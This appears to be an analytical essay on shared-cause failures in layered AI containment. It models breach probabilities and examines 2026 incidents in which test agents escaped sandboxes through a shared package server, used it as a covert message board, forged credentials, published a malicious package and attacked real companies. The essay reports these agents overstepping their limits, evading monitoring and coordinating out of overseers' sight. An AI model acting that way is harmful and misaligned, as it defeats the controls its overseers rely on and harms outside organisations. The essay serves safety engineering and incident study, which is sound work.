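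Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, gives a matching formula for two safety barriers at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. He writes it as an approximate equality instead of a bound because his common-cause probability covers only cases in which both barriers fail. He calls the formula illustrative and gives no numbers for it. His example is a set of systems that detect different signs of trouble, such as electrical faults and stray particles, but may all rely on the same equipment to dump the beam. Similarly, a developer might have several independent detectors whose alarms all go to one person on call.

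The bound can be much too pessimistic, because a shared cause may weaken the layers without defeating them all. Zitrou describes a parametric model for this case, the binomial failure rate model, in which each component has a fixed probability of failing whenever a shock strikes the system. If the cause in the running example gave each of the four layers a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, it would contribute 0.001 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.00006, and the breach probability would be about 0.00007. To claim the lower figure, a developer would need evidence of how the layers perform while the cause is present, which tests under normal conditions do not provide.

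### Causes that come and go, and causes that stay

A γ of 0.001 can mean either that the shared cause arises anew on one attempt in 1,000, or that it has a one in 1,000 chance of being present from the start and staying.

Engineers make a similar distinction for equipment on standby. Zitrou separates failures that a demand causes, such as a generator breaking under the strain of starting, from failures that a demand only reveals, such as corrosion that set in while the generator was idle. Similarly, an agent causes a failure if its requests overload a server that runs both egress control and monitoring, but only reveals one if a configuration error had already switched both off the month before.

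Over 10,000 attempts on the invented system, the difference is enormous:

| How long the shared cause lasts | Chance of at least one breach | Expected number of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | More than 99.99% | 10.1 |
| A batch of 100 attempts | 18% | 10.1 |
| All 10,000 attempts | 9.6% | 10.1 |

The top row is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the breach probability of 0.00101. For the bottom row, there is a 0.001 chance that the shared cause is present and every attempt succeeds. Otherwise, the layers fail independently and the chance of at least one breach is 9.5%, the same as in the calculation without the shared cause. The total is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.095, or 9.6%. The expected number of breaches is the same in every row because each attempt, taken alone, still has a 0.00101 probability of success.

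With the persistent cause, almost no system would have close to the average of 10.1 breaches in 10,000 attempts. About 90% would have no breaches, and nearly all the rest would have one or two, from independent failures. One system in 1,000 would be breached on all 10,000 attempts, and these breaches account for 99% of the expected total.

The expected number of breaches overstates the damage from a persistent cause if detection works, because somebody would presumably notice before the ten-thousandth breach. But a cause that defeats every layer also defeats monitoring. For example, the internet connection on Anthropic's test machines went unnoticed for months.

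Persistence also limits what a test can establish. After 10,000 attempts on one system without a breach, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0003 on the breach probability. This bound is reasonable for that system as it stands, but it is little evidence about the next system the same team sets up, or about the same system after a configuration change, because the 10,000 attempts are only a single trial of whether a persistent cause is present. Bounding γ at 0.001 would take about 3,000 separately configured systems, all free of the cause. Each system could be tested with few attempts, since a flaw that opens every layer would show on the first one.

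If a persistent fault can appear at any time, γ depends on how often inspectors check for it. Suppose faults appear at random at a rate of λ per week, and inspectors check every T weeks and repair whatever they find. The probability that a fault is present t weeks after a check is 1 − e^(−λt), which is about λt when λt is small. The average of λt from t = 0 to t = T is λT/2, so γ is about λT/2. If a fault appears once in 500 weeks on average and inspectors check weekly, γ is about 1/500 × 1/2, or 0.001. Checking every ten weeks instead would raise γ to about 0.01 and increase the breach probability, even with no change to the layers.

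### A shared fault in the five-stage model

Ozer and colleagues left shared faults out of their simulation, but adding one doesn't require rerunning it. The calculation below uses their published figures, but it is approximate and is not one of their results.

Assume that in 1% of runs, a misconfiguration opens the containment, exposes usable credentials, leaves the agent's access in place and disables monitoring and authorization. The last four stages then succeed with certainty, and an incident happens whenever the agent takes the forbidden shortcut in the first stage, which has a probability of about 0.36 with average inputs. The other 99% of runs go as before. For layered controls:

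0.01 × 0.36 + 0.99 × 0.00301 ≈ 0.0066

| Configuration | Original incident rate | Reduction from weak controls | Rate with the shared fault | Reduction from weak controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak controls | 2.50% | – | 2.83% | – |
| Isolation only | 1.87% | 25% | 2.21% | 22% |
| Monitoring only | 1.09% | 56% | 1.44% | 49% |
| Layered | 0.30% | 88% | 0.66% | 77% |

The misconfiguration adds roughly a third of a percentage point to the incident rate of every configuration. This raises the rate for weak controls by about an eighth. It more than doubles the rate for layered controls, which rarely fail for other reasons, and so causes more than half of their incidents. Even if all four controls otherwise worked perfectly, the rate would not fall below 0.36%.

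The ranking of the four configurations does not change, and layered controls remain well worth having. However, their advantage depends heavily on the assumption that the misconfiguration is present in 1% of runs. If it were present in 5%, layered controls would have an incident rate of about 2.1%, against 4.2% for weak controls, a reduction of only 50%.

The comparison also assumes that the fault is equally common in every configuration. If it affected only the layered system, perhaps because one management tool controlled all its layers, the reduction in the 1% case would be between 73% and 74%. A fault that weakened the controls without disabling them would do less damage. Strong controls might include checks that catch misconfigurations early. The layered system would then have the fault less often than the weak one and keep more of its original advantage.

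## Shared software, credentials and infrastructure: the 2026 breach of Hugging Face

That calculation assumed a misconfiguration, but the breach of Hugging Face had a real shared cause, a package server that several layers of OpenAI's containment depended on. A package server stores copies of the software packages that programmers install, so that other machines do not have to download them from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the problem began in the spring of 2026, when agents started using this server in ways nobody had intended.

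### The layers in place

OpenAI gave each run its own container and set the network rules separately from the container. The rules varied with the task. Some runs were meant to have no internet access, while others could fetch web pages through WebCache, an internal service with central controls. Agents got packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted itself. Many workloads logged in to it with the same credential. A security tool monitored the research environment, and on-call staff responded to its alerts.

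Besides switching off its classifiers, OpenAI ran the tests without the standing instructions it uses in its products or auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that monitors of the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write down as they work, did not run on these evaluations. The company already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. Classifiers would have interfered with a test of the models' full capability, but monitors could have run without interfering, so the purpose of the test does not explain why the monitors did not run.

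OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because the company made it in hindsight, after improving its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. A page also helps only if the people who receive it stop the run, which they did not do in June.

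### Warning signs in May and June

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make the package server fetch the files, but failed and left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem deliberately left a note there asking for a protein database file it needed. From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. The shared credential already allowed this, so the agents did not have to exploit any flaw.

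By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server, partly with the help of information on the message board. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and several cases of forbidden internet access.

Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload reached the internet through WebCache, found Hugging Face keys that people had left exposed, and used them to write files to Hugging Face. This incident meets the definition of a containment breach, and it happened more than six weeks before the July intrusion that made the news. OpenAI has no evidence that the two were connected.

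On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, compromised the package server. They used the shared credential and another previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access, and created two administrator accounts. They could soon run their own commands on the server.

On 27 June, the monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the package server to leave each other messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. An event tree would count this as a failure of the monitoring layer, even though the alarm worked and the responders largely understood what was happening. A developer who measured only how often the tool detects an intrusion would have recorded a success.

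### The repair and the second way out

The agents kept using the server so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised account and the scripts the agents had installed. The responders took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the requests agents could make. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response were unaware of the board or its significance, although the on-call staff had identified it on 27 June and another team had seen it in May.

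Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website through the server again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board, this time in folder names. The server accepted the requests without a login, so the agents did not need the shared credential for the board.

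The repair was nearly an experiment on what connected the layers, because OpenAI removed the shared credential but kept the shared server. The agents regained both internet access and a message board within about a day. The server was enough without the credential, though the credential had made their work easier. The comparison is imperfect because the main model involved had been in training while the first board existed and may have learned to look for another.

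One layer did work on 9 July. An agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet, but the outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package server. An engineer who tested the network controls with direct connections would have found nothing wrong with them.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where agents in other evaluations could access them. The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

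OpenAI's monitoring tool next raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about unusual use of identities associated with the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, and on 20 July they connected the activity to Hugging Face. None of the alerts OpenAI describes, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, was about traffic going to the internet through the package server.

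### Two event trees

This tree is a reconstruction of what a planner who knew OpenAI's containment layers in the spring of 2026 might have drawn. It does not come from an OpenAI document.

```
Agent tries to act outside its sandbox
├─ Container holds: stopped
└─ Container fails
   ├─ Network controls hold: near miss
   └─ Network controls fail
      ├─ Credential limits hold: near miss
      └─ Credential limits fail
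         ├─ Staff stop the run in time: near miss
         └─ Nobody stops it in time: BREACH
```

The evidence supports a different tree:

```
Agent tries to act outside its sandbox
├─ Direct connection
│  └─ Network controls refuse it (9 July)
└─ Request through the package server
   ├─ Server refuses it (6 July)
   └─ Server forwards it [shared component]
      ├─ Agent has no usable outside account: near miss
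      └─ Agent finds an account, or gets one from
         the message board [shared component;
         before the repair, also shared credential]
         ├─ Staff stop the run in time: near miss
         └─ Run continues [shared belief]: BREACH
```

An agent could send requests to the package server from inside an intact sandbox because installing packages was permitted, so the breach did not require the container to fail. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes the server as one of the agent's main permitted routes to the internet. A stronger container would have lowered the planner's estimate of the breach probability but left this route open.

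In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that after exploiting the package server, the models had to move through the research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. According to the August post, the package server itself had internet access so that it could download packages. An analyst relying on the July account would therefore have included barriers that the models did not have to cross.

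The shared component was a single server that acted as a permitted tool, a route to the internet and a message channel. Agents in different containers could exchange messages through it, which weakened the separation between runs. It also defeated the network controls by forwarding requests, and the limits on credentials by giving agents administrator access. A diagram with a separate box for each protection would have shown three separate protections, even though the same server compromised all of them.

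Boolean algebra gives the size of the error. Let S be the event that agents can misuse the server in all three ways, and let A, B and C be separate faults in the three protections. Each protection fails if S happens or if its own fault does, so all three fail together when:

(S or A) and (S or B) and (S or C) = S or (A and B and C)

The shared fault counts only once, as the flawed proxy did in the invented system. If the separate faults are negligible and S has probability s, the joint probability of the three brackets is s, which corresponds to γ. A planner who multiplies the three probabilities gets s³ instead.

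The shared credential connected workloads that should have been separate, so any of the many agents using it could exploit a weakness in its permissions. The administrator access of 26 June also started from this credential. By 8 July, OpenAI had removed dependence on the shared credential from new workloads, so the tree marks this dependence only before the repair.

A shared belief that the package server would do little except deliver packages would explain several of OpenAI's decisions, although OpenAI does not describe the problem this way. Designers gave the server internet access and let sandboxes reach it. In June, staff let a run continue after seeing agents misuse the server, and in July the company restarted evaluations after repairing the flaws it knew about. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but agents then combined previously unknown flaws in the server that the sandbox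 could reach. If one mistaken belief guides network design, the choice of what to monitor and the response to alarms, these layers can fail together even on separate machines.

Some of OpenAI's critics trusted the same kind of component. OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing*, a blog post from a company that makes software for AI agents, recommends that agents install packages from an internal Artifactory server or a similar product. OpenHands argues that if such a server is compromised, the agent fails but does not escape. This design is safer than OpenAI's because it also requires strict firewall rules and no contact with outside hosts. But such a server could still carry messages between sandboxes, and the claim that the agent cannot escape holds only if the firewall also covers the server.

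### Hugging Face's account

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew whose agents had attacked it. In the disclosure, the company explains that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the system that processes uploaded data. The agents then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

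Credentials therefore connected the layers inside Hugging Face too. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the agents relied mainly on exposed service credentials once they could run code. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. According to its later timeline, quoted in Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test.

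Hugging Face detected the intrusion while OpenAI was still unaware of it, using its own system in which a language model picks out important security signals. No published account suggests that this system shared any component or credential with OpenAI's containment. This is some evidence that independent monitoring is useful, although it is only one case and the agents had already broken out when the intrusion was detected.

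Hugging Face planned to rely on commercial AI models to investigate the attack, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company instead used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

### Poor configuration or a limit of layering

OpenAI concluded from the incident that controls must be independent of one another. It also warns that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". The layers' fault trees are combined for the same reason.

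Several critics think this makes an ordinary mistake sound like a new kind of problem. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, argues that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". She quotes Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jason Keirstead, of the company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that agents did not need access to the package server, because people or other agents could have put the requested packages in a read-only location. He added that high-security tests commonly use a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction.

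Later evidence supports part of this criticism. Keirstead's design would have removed both the message board and the route to the internet, as long as the agents could not write to the shared location or misuse their package requests. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that security researchers considered the attack noisy and its techniques old. Both points suggest that better engineering could have prevented much of the damage.

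OpenAI was monitoring the environment, contrary to Keirstead's impression that nobody was, and its monitoring tool raised an alarm two weeks before the intrusion. Poor configuration only partly explains the breach, because the agents also relied on flaws in the package server that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. An administrator could not have patched those flaws in advance, but could have limited their effect by giving the server no route to the internet.

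The criticism is therefore compatible with OpenAI's conclusion. The outbound controls worked wherever the agents could not bypass them, so the incident does not show that layered containment must fail. It does show that the number of layers on a diagram can be misleading when one badly placed server undermines several of them. A breach estimate has to include such a shared weakness, whether it came from carelessness or from an unknown flaw.

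The critics are more optimistic than OpenAI about how easily a developer can avoid such weaknesses. OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness, since some tasks needed packages or web pages. A developer can replace one shared server with a safer arrangement, but the sandboxes will still run on shared hardware and administrators will still manage them with shared tools.

### Other components that layers share

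The same analysis applies to any component that more than one layer relies on. OpenAI's report provides evidence about several such components, much of it from the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says these attacks did not contribute to the breach of Hugging Face.

| Shared component | Layers that may depend on it | Evidence from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Package server | Separation between runs, egress control, credential limits | Agents used it as a message board and a route to the internet |
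| Store of container images | Isolation of every sandbox built from those images | Agents replaced a trusted image with their own, but OpenAI found no sign that any workload ran it |
| Operating-system kernel | Container isolation, and any network rules or sensors on the same machine | A publicly known flaw gave agents full control of a machine beneath the package server |
| Hypervisor | Isolation of every virtual machine on the same host | OpenAI describes no failure of this component |
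| Identity service and secrets store | Credential limits, and administration of the network and monitoring | Agents forged administrator credentials and read 956 stored secrets |
| Logging system | Monitoring, incident response and later reviews | The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors |

Containers on one machine share a kernel, so a single kernel flaw can defeat all of them. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, by a specialist in container technology, concludes that "containers don't contain" because of such flaws. It also warns that a common remedy, running the same kernel version on every machine, may make matters worse, because an agent with one working exploit can reuse it across the whole fleet.

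Virtual machines reduce this dependence. The Stack reports that Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, said in a talk on 1 July that running agents in small virtual machines makes escape much harder but not impossible. An agent that took over the kernel of one of these machines would still have to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, or through the simulated devices that connect them to storage and networks. However, all the sandboxes on a host share the hypervisor. It usually gives an agent less to attack than a full kernel does, but one flaw in it could still open every sandbox on the host.

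On the day of that talk, agents already had administrator control of the package server. Small virtual machines would not have blocked that route, because the agents could reach the server by design.

Identity services are harder to divide, because their purpose is to let one system decide who may use many others. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign its credentials. Six days later, agents in a separate run found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. The stolen key thus connected two runs that used different models. It also remained usable after ordinary clean-up, because agents that can issue new credentials do not need to keep an old account open.

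The stolen access spread to other layers. Agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud services and used them to create public load balancers, which direct incoming internet traffic to internal machines. This potentially exposed part of the research infrastructure to the internet. An event tree that treated credential limits and network controls as independent would not account for the failure of one leading to the failure of the other.

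If agents could delete or alter the logs, responders might receive no alarm, and later counts of each layer's failures would be too low. A second copy of the logs protects against this only if the credentials that can change the first copy cannot change the second. OpenAI does not report that agents used the stolen sensor credentials to interfere with its monitoring.

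## Operator error, misconfiguration and shared suppliers

Layers that run on separate machines with separate credentials can still depend on the same people. To set up a thousand sandboxes, an engineer usually writes one configuration template, and software copies it to every machine. If the template mistakenly puts the sandboxes on a network that has internet access and does not send its logs to the monitoring system, that one error disables egress control and monitoring in all of them.

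Suppose the engineer has a one in 1,000 chance of making this mistake. The average number of faulty sandboxes is the same as if she had configured each one separately, but with the template either all of them are faulty or none are. This makes the fault easier to find, because inspecting any one sandbox reveals it. If 1,000 sandboxes were configured separately and one was faulty, inspecting ten of them would find it only 1% of the time.

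Whoever inspects the sandbox has to know what the settings should be. An engineer who checks her own work will probably notice a mistyped address. But if she wrongly believes that a test should have internet access, she will open the connection and then approve it when she checks. A colleague who checks the setting against her notes will probably approve it too.

### The tests run by Irregular

In 2026, four AI developers disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during tests run by the same outside firm, Irregular. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* describes it as a Tel Aviv company with about 35 employees, one of the few that specialise in advanced security tests of AI models. Several of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information.

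Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, each from a different fictional scenario. In one, the invented target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company in four runs, found the real one on the internet, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 read instructions for employees of an invented company to install a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude stole and used. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

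A fourth incident became known in August but had happened in January, before the other three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes it to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model had accidentally disabled its target by giving it a duplicate network address. It tried and failed eight times to exit the task, then attacked someone else's machine. A working exit might have prevented the attack even with the internet connection open.

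OpenAI (2026) followed on 4 August. Irregular had told the company six days earlier that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. The model used a basic weakness and then operated the site with credentials it had found. OpenAI stressed that this incident was separate from the breach of Hugging Face.

Meta's disclosure came a day later, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

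Google's three intrusions dated from May, and Irregular told the company about them in late July, but Google did not confirm them until 18 September. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google argued that the intrusions did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it detected the mistake.

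| Developer | Disclosure | Did the developer or tester tell the model it was offline? | Did the fictional target share a real name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (four incidents) | 30 July and 9 September | Yes, in all four | In at least one |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 5 August | Not established | Not established |
| Google | 18 September | Not established | Yes, according to press reports |

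### Whether it was one misconfiguration

In all these cases, the test machines had internet access they should not have had. Irregular wrote in an August post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, that all the disclosures after Anthropic's concerned "the same underlying issue", which came from a single evaluation scenario. It later told reporters the same about Google's case.

The evidence supports the claim well for OpenAI's case and for Anthropic's incident with the shared name. Irregular wrote that models from several customers had attacked the same real domain. OpenAI reported that Irregular had told it about related incidents involving other labs in the same testing environment.

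Irregular's account is harder to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. Anthropic's first three incidents came from three scenarios, so a single scenario cannot explain them all, though one wrong network setting might. Google reported intrusions at three companies, while Irregular's post mentions only the matching domain and one site with a similar name. Irregular also wrote that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google did not comment until a month later. Irregular's statement is the only evidence that Meta's case involved the same scenario.

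Irregular has not published which setting was wrong. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said at a conference that "isolation guards were not set up as they were intended", according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He blamed human error and time pressure, and said the fix took less than a day. If one setting caused every case, it was wrong in January and still wrong in May.

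The open internet connection mattered more than the matching name, though the name has received a lot of attention. A model without internet access could not have reached the real company, whatever the company was called. The PyPI attack and the scan of 9,000 targets required internet access but not a matching name, so the more frequent name checks that Irregular plans would not have prevented either.

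Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, doubts that more frequent checks would have caught even the matching name. He told The Record, in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, that Irregular gave three different explanations for the match: human oversight, a domain too obscure to find, and the possibility that new domains appear after a test is designed. Repeated checks directly address only the third explanation.

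### One false belief behind two layers

Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, Anthropic believed that the test machines had no internet access. As a result, the open connection went unnoticed, and Anthropic's prompt told Claude, incorrectly, that it was in a simulation without internet access. Egress control and the model's restraint, which look like very different layers, both depended on that statement being true.

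A model's restraint depends on recognising that a target is real. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, because it did not recognise the organisations that certified its connections and the machines' date was in 2026. A model that had not been told it was offline might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

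Testing restraint separately can miss this dependence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network is open by mistake in 1% of runs. In those runs, the model attacks an outside system 0.1% of the time if the developer tells it that it has internet access, and 5% of the time if the developer tells it that it has none. If every prompt describes the machines as offline, the prompt is false in exactly the runs where the network is open, so the probability of an attack is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. An analyst who measures restraint under truthful prompts would instead multiply 0.01 by 0.001 and get 0.00001, which is one-fiftieth of the correct figure.

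The false statement only partly explains why restraint failed. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. The internal research model had received the same false statement but stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns that these cases were not a controlled comparison. They also cannot be used to estimate how often restraint fails, because Anthropic selected only cases in which an intrusion had happened.

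The review that followed also had a gap. Anthropic first searched transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, but the AI agent doing the search missed a set from tests that also had access. A search that starts from runs already under suspicion is likely to miss runs that people still wrongly believe had no internet access. Anthropic found the January incident while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation organisation. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

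### One supplier, several customers

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that four labs independently losing control of their models would be evidence about the models' capability, while one misconfigured test environment is a supplier management problem. Woodward objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Both are right, because they are counting different things. An analyst should count every intrusion when estimating the harm, but only one event when estimating how often a supplier makes such a mistake, if Irregular's account is correct.

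Suppose four developers each face a 1% chance per year that their test supplier leaves internet access open. The expected number of affected developers is 0.04 whether they share a supplier or not. With four independent suppliers, the chance that all four developers are affected in the same year is one in 100 million. With one supplier that uses the same configuration for all of them, the chance is one in 100.

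Developers hire outside evaluators partly to get an independent assessment. But Irregular also supplied the environment, so its customers depended on it for containment. A customer can specify the permitted targets correctly and still have its model run on a machine with the wrong connection. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that customers also depend on the supplier's records. If an evaluator discovers months later that a configuration was wrong, its customers need to know whether their own tests used it.

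The public has even less information. In August, Martin (2026) asked Irregular whether other clients were affected, and the company declined to answer (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google had already been affected. An estimate of the incident rate based on public disclosures that month would have left out Google's three intrusions and Anthropic's January incident.

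A shared supplier can also spread a warning quickly. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Four suppliers with four separate faults would each have had to find their own fault. Still, Anthropic had begun looking only because OpenAI disclosed an unrelated breach.

### Dependence between human checks

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make mistakes. The standard American reference is the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia National Laboratories wrote for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. They give each task a basic error probability, N, and raise it if an earlier, related task has just failed. The table applies their five levels of dependence to two checks that each miss a fault with probability 0.01.

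| Dependence | Probability that the second check fails, given that the first has | With N = 0.01 | Both checks fail | Compared with multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.060 | 0.0006 | 6 times |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.151 | 0.0015 | 15 times |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.0051 | 51 times |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 times |

The three middle formulas have the form w + (1 − w)N. With probability w, the second check repeats the first one's failure; otherwise, it fails at its usual rate, N. The value of w is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. When both checks have the same basic error probability, w is also their correlation coefficient, so moderate dependence corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.14.

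The second checker's conditional failure probability cannot fall below w, however careful she is. Suppose a company trains her until N for her own check falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Under moderate dependence, the chance that she misses a fault the first checker missed falls only from 0.151 to 0.144. Reducing the dependence from moderate to low, without any training, would lower it to 0.060.

Analysts judge the level of dependence by considering whether the same person does both tasks, how close together the tasks are in time and place, and whether both rely on the same information. They might rate dependence as high if an engineer checks her own configuration the same afternoon, moderate if a colleague checks it using her notes, and low if a customer uses its own written requirements to test the connection.

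The formulas assume that somebody performs the second check. Anthropic wrote that carefully validating every internet path before the tests began would have helped to find the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. If each company assumed that the other had confirmed the isolation, nobody performed the second check, and its failure probability was 1 whether or not the checks were dependent.

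### False alarms and deadlines

Two people who never speak to each other can still make mistakes at the same time if they work under the same conditions. For example, both may pay less attention as false alarms accumulate, which is known as alarm fatigue. This is a particular problem in hacking tests because the models are supposed to attack things. Irregular wrote that existing monitoring tools flag most of the models' legitimate actions, while the intrusions occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

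Suppose at most one run in 10,000 has a real intrusion, and a monitor raises an alarm on every such run and on half of the others. Over 10,000 runs, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms, and a reviewer who dismissed every alarm would be right at least 99.98% of the time. A second detector that reports to the same reviewer could make matters worse, because its alarms would leave her less time to check those from the first.

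Irregular's plans include much more manual review of what models do. Justin Elze, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that this seemed like a problem to solve before offering such tests. Extra review is also of limited use because intrusions are rare. If five out of 50,000 runs contained an intrusion and reviewers read a random 1% of the transcripts, they would have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one. Trying to open an outside web page from the sandbox before the first run would have revealed the open connection directly.

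Deadlines are also a shared cause of human error. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which typically involves thousands of simulations or more. A rushed engineer is more likely to choose the wrong setting, and the colleague who reviews that choice is probably rushed too.

For instance, two people might each miss 1% of faults on ordinary days and 30% on the one day in ten when a shared deadline is near. Each misses 3.9% of faults on average, but the probability that both miss the same fault is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.3², or about 0.0091. This is six times the 0.0015 found by multiplying their average rates. Once the first person has missed a fault, the second misses it 23% of the time. Swain and Guttmann's formula for moderate dependence would give 18%, so the deadline alone produces more than moderate dependence between people who otherwise work separately.

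### From control rooms to software teams

Swain and Guttmann wrote for nuclear plants, where trained operators follow written procedures and use familiar controls. There is little reason to expect their basic error probabilities to hold for engineers who set up test environments. An engineer may do something slightly different every week, and software may copy her mistake a thousand times. Mistakes may also take longer to notice. A plant operator often sees the effect of flipping the wrong switch within minutes, while an open internet connection can go unnoticed for months.

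The dependence formulas are less sensitive to this problem, because the probability that the second check fails hardly changes with N when N is small. Under moderate dependence, that probability is between 14% and 15% for any N up to 0.01. The result depends on the level of dependence the analyst chooses, and the values of w were themselves largely judgments. Using the formulas for a software team is better than assuming independence, but the factor of 15 is only an illustration.

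A developer could measure the dependence between its own reviewers by planting wrong settings and recording who notices them. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 of 200 planted faults, with eight missed by both. If they were independent, they would both miss about two. The second reviewer misses 40% of the faults that got past the first, which corresponds to a w of about 0.33, between moderate and high dependence. The planted faults would have to include misunderstandings about what a test requires, such as a specification that wrongly calls for internet access, because typing errors alone would make the reviewers look more independent than they are.

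## The contained AI as a cause shared by every layer

A developer can run the layers on separate servers and give each check to a different person, but every layer still has to contain the same AI. Unlike water in a reactor pipe, a capable AI may look for the weakest point and get better at finding it. It may also make thousands of attempts.

### Skill that weakens every layer

Suppose a developer puts a stronger model into the invented four-layer system, and the model's skill doubles the failure probability of every layer. The multiplicative estimate rises 16-fold, from 0.00001 to 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.00016. The change in any single layer would not look alarming, since isolation would stop 90% of attempts instead of 95%, and egress control 96% instead of 98%. But with n layers, doubling each failure probability multiplies the estimate by 2ⁿ, so the more layers an estimate relies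 on, the more sensitive it is to the model's skill.

An analyst also needs to know which model is making the attempts. If each model makes half of them, the layers' average failure probabilities are 0.075, 0.03, 0.15 and 0.15. Multiplying these gives about 0.00005, but the true average breach probability is 0.000085, halfway between 0.00001 and 0.00016. This is the varying-difficulty model again, with difficulty depending on the agent's skill.

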